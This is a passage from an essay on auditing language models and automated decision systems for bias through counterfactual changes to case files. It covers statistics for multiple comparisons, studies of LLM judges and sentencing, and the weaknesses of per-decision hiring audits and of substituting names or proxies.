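C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j comparisons from N. For 96 comparisons, the chance of 16 or more false alarms is about 3%. The main results list 37 significant comparisons for Qwen2.5 72B and 26 for Qwen2.5 7B.

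The comparisons are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. The tests for homosexual and bisexual defendants both use the heterosexual version as the baseline, so an odd answer to that version shifts both estimates. If all three versions are equally noisy, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The labels also appear to share the same 1,100 judgments, so peculiarities in those judgments could affect many comparisons at once.

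Dependence does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. If r is the average correlation between one comparison being significant and another being significant, then:

variance of the count = N × τ × (1 − τ) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The standard deviation of the count is 2.9 when r = 0. When r = 0.05, it is about 7, so 16 significant results would not be unusual.

The larger counts are harder to explain by correlation. By a rough calculation, r would have to be about 0.1 for a count of 26 to be unsurprising, and about 0.3 for a count of 37. Shared reference values could not produce correlations that large, because they connect only a few dozen of the 4,560 possible pairs of comparisons. The published probabilities are probably too small, but the finding that these two models respond to facts that should not matter seems sound.

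An auditor can avoid the assumption by simulation. The auditor flips a coin for each judgment and, on heads, reverses the sign of all its differences. After doing this for every judgment, the auditor counts the significant results again. Repeating the whole procedure several thousand times shows how large the count gets by chance, while preserving the dependence between labels.

### Newer models

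The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on current ones. Related tests suggest that the problem persists. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) had 18 models assess transcripts of calls handled by contact-centre staff. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of their judgements changed when details that should not matter were altered.

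Larger models generally did better in that study, whereas *LLMs on Trial* found no benefit from size. Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini (83% against 81%) but had a higher flip rate (8.5% against 6.3%). GPT-4o mini was only slightly less accurate than either, at 79%, but had the highest flip rate of the three, at 10.9%.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used 20 frontier models as simulated American jurors and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu held the facts of each case fixed and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. An emotional appeal could backfire, and the political outlook the prompt assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

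### Precedent, sympathy and prestige

Other experiments on language models copy earlier ones in which different judges decided different versions of the same case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges different versions of a simulated war-crimes appeal, varying a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics.

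The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. With only 31 judges, the margin of error is probably around 30 points either way. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's characteristics, so reading them would not have revealed the defendant's effect on their decisions. An auditor should be just as wary of a language model's explanation of its own decision.

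*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 law students who decided the same case followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that GPT-4o behaved like the students when given the case. Asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule did not change this, nor did telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran), GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

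Their later study gave GPT-5 a different problem, deciding which state's law applied to a car accident, and the model made no legal errors. Human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes misread the facts or the law, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The human results come from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which tested 61 federal judges and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. The later study therefore shows that GPT-5 applied the rules more reliably than the judges did, but not that it was less open to sympathy.

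*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) found that newer models respond to some irrelevant facts. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking) on short invented cases, and compared the results with earlier studies of people.

| Fact altered | Effect in the models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|
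| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Student's moral character rated 0.5 to 1.9 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 points higher |
| Employer is a prestigious company | Compensation 1.6 to 3.0 times as high | 3 times |
| Embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence from 3 months shorter to 13 months longer | 8 months longer |
| Expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier out of 10 | 1.5 points likelier |

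The models favoured victims at least as much as people did, and the effects of prestige were mostly weaker. But Liu averaged only ten valid answers per prompt, and these varied widely, with Gemini's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million. The largest award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary company averaged $24.3 million and so totalled only $243 million. If the prestigious company's average of $74.5 million also came from ten awards, removing the largest would lower it to about $47 million, and the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.9.

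Liu also excluded refusals, so Claude Sonnet 4 has no result for the embezzler or the expert witness. An auditor should count refusals as an outcome, because a model that refuses more often in one version of a case than in the other is treating the two versions differently.

Occupation may be legally relevant in the embezzlement case, too. The doctor stole from patients, and US guidelines lengthen sentences for people who abuse a position of trust. *LLMs on Trial* excluded bribery from its test of occupation for a similar reason.

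### Why the findings differ

GPT-4o had to uphold or overturn a decision, while the models in *LLMs on Trial* chose a sentence in months. Small effects are much easier to see in a number. If a sympathetic defendant lowers the probability a model assigns to upholding from 95% to 90%, and the model always picks the more likely answer, its decision doesn't change, whereas a 5% cut to a 60-month sentence shows up as a three-month difference.

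How much discretion the law leaves probably matters too. A precedent or a choice-of-law rule points to an answer, and a model that has learned the rule can follow it. A sentencing range or an award of damages leaves a lot open, and the largest effect of prestige in Liu's study was on compensation.

The instructions also strongly affect the models' decisions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and human participants. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, which it did not do in Posner and Saran's experiment.

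Sympathy is also an obvious distraction, which GPT-4o could identify and set aside in its reasoning. In *LLMs on Trial*, the prompt forbade explanations and the altered fact was one sentence in a long file. That study could also detect a change of 2% because it used 1,100 judgments, while the GPT-4o test used one appeal and could detect only large effects. The lack of an effect from sympathy in a war-crimes appeal is therefore little reassurance about a system that sets sentences, prices or credit limits.

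### Auditing one decision at a time

An organisation can also run the test on every decision it makes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes this for software that screens job applicants. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their known proxies, and sets them all to the values of the advantaged group. The system then scores the applicant again:

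shift = actual score − score with the listed attributes neutralised

The program flags an applicant if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. This flag is much stronger evidence than an outcome flag in the two-stage method, because there is always an altered case that got a different answer from the same system. An outcome flag marks a decision as unusual without showing why.

Without hiring data, Barach tested the idea on COMPAS records and on census records, where a high income counted as a successful application. Barach trained the simple models being audited, using race as an input for both datasets and adding sex and age for the census data. Changing the attributes flipped 8.0% of decisions on the census data, but only 0.9% of applicants went from rejection to passing. The other flips must have gone from passing to rejection.

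Men's actual scores were 7.5 points higher on average than their neutralised ones, which does not fit the method as described. The score of a man who already has the advantaged value of every attribute should not change. Either the age attribute accounts for the difference or the program used a different baseline from the one in the paper.

Barach reports that ranking decisions by the size of the shift found flipped decisions with an AUC of 0.963. The shift comes from the same two scores that define a flip, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, but the test already identifies all of them. They are 0.9% of about 14,650 people, or roughly 130, and a reviewer could read only those files.

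The test's main weakness is that it misses any proxy nobody listed. When Barach corrected every flagged decision in the census data, the impact ratio for sex rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below 0.8. Barach had classed education and working hours as merit, and both correlate with sex. Whether the remaining gap is a problem depends on whether an employer is allowed to use those inputs.

### When the altered case is a poor stand-in

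Changing a label leaves its proxies in place. If the auditor adds a line to the lender's files stating each applicant's race, software that ignores the line will give the same scores, and the postcode will still lower people's scores by 20 points. The auditor has to change the postcode itself. The auditor also needs to test suspected proxies together, because a system might penalise only a certain combination of postcode and school.

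It is harder to find out how the software would treat an applicant who had always belonged to the other group. That person might have a different postcode, school and income. Giving Group A the same mix of postcodes as Group B would close the whole 12-point gap in the earlier example. But the lender may lawfully use income, so the auditor has to decide which facts to change along with race. An auditor using the input-change test doesn't need to predict outcomes, but still has to classify the inputs as legally relevant or irrelevant.

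Auditors of text-based systems often change a name instead of stating a race. Names can also suggest age, religion, social class or immigrant background, so a change in the answer may not be due to race. Running more cases with the same two names only measures the difference between those names more precisely. Suppose names within each group differ in their effect on a score with a standard deviation of three points, and race itself has no effect. The scores for one name from each group will typically differ by about four points. With 20 names from each group, the average scores will typically differ by about one point. Auditors should therefore use many names from each group and match them, as far as possible, on the other things they suggest.

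An altered fact can also carry legitimate information. GLM 4 gave sentences about 7% longer when the court hearing the case was listed in the file as a high court instead of a primary court. Higher courts in China usually hear more serious cases, so the model may have treated the court as a clue to how serious the crime was. The test shows that the sentence depended on the court, but it doesn't show why.

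Some alterations would never occur in practice. With Gemini Flash 1.5, sentences were about 12% longer when the judge was described as having no savings, a fact that no ordinary judgment would mention. In other versions, the new statement contradicted the rest of the file, and the prompt told the model to believe the new statement. A model's answer to such a file may be weak evidence of how it handles real files. An auditor should start with attributes that the system receives in practice, and have someone who knows the work check a sample of the altered files.

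The prompt matters as much as the case file. A company that uses a language model adds its own instructions, documents and cut-offs, and may later change any of them. Katz and Zamir's results show how much a single instruction can change the outcome. The auditor should therefore run test cases through the deployed system, in the same form as real cases, and repeat the test after each update. A vendor's results for the underlying model can't replace these tests.

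Staff may also overrule the output. Suppose changing applicants from Group A to Group B turns 100 approvals into refusals, and loan officers reverse 60 of them. The software relies on group membership in all 100 cases, but only 40 applicants lose a loan. Staff can also make things worse, as they did in the Dutch student grant checks. If the log records both the recommendation and the final decision, the auditor can examine the changes staff made, but this involves all the difficulties of comparing different people. Alternatively, the auditor can give different versions of the same file to different loan officers, as Spamann and Klöhn did with judges.
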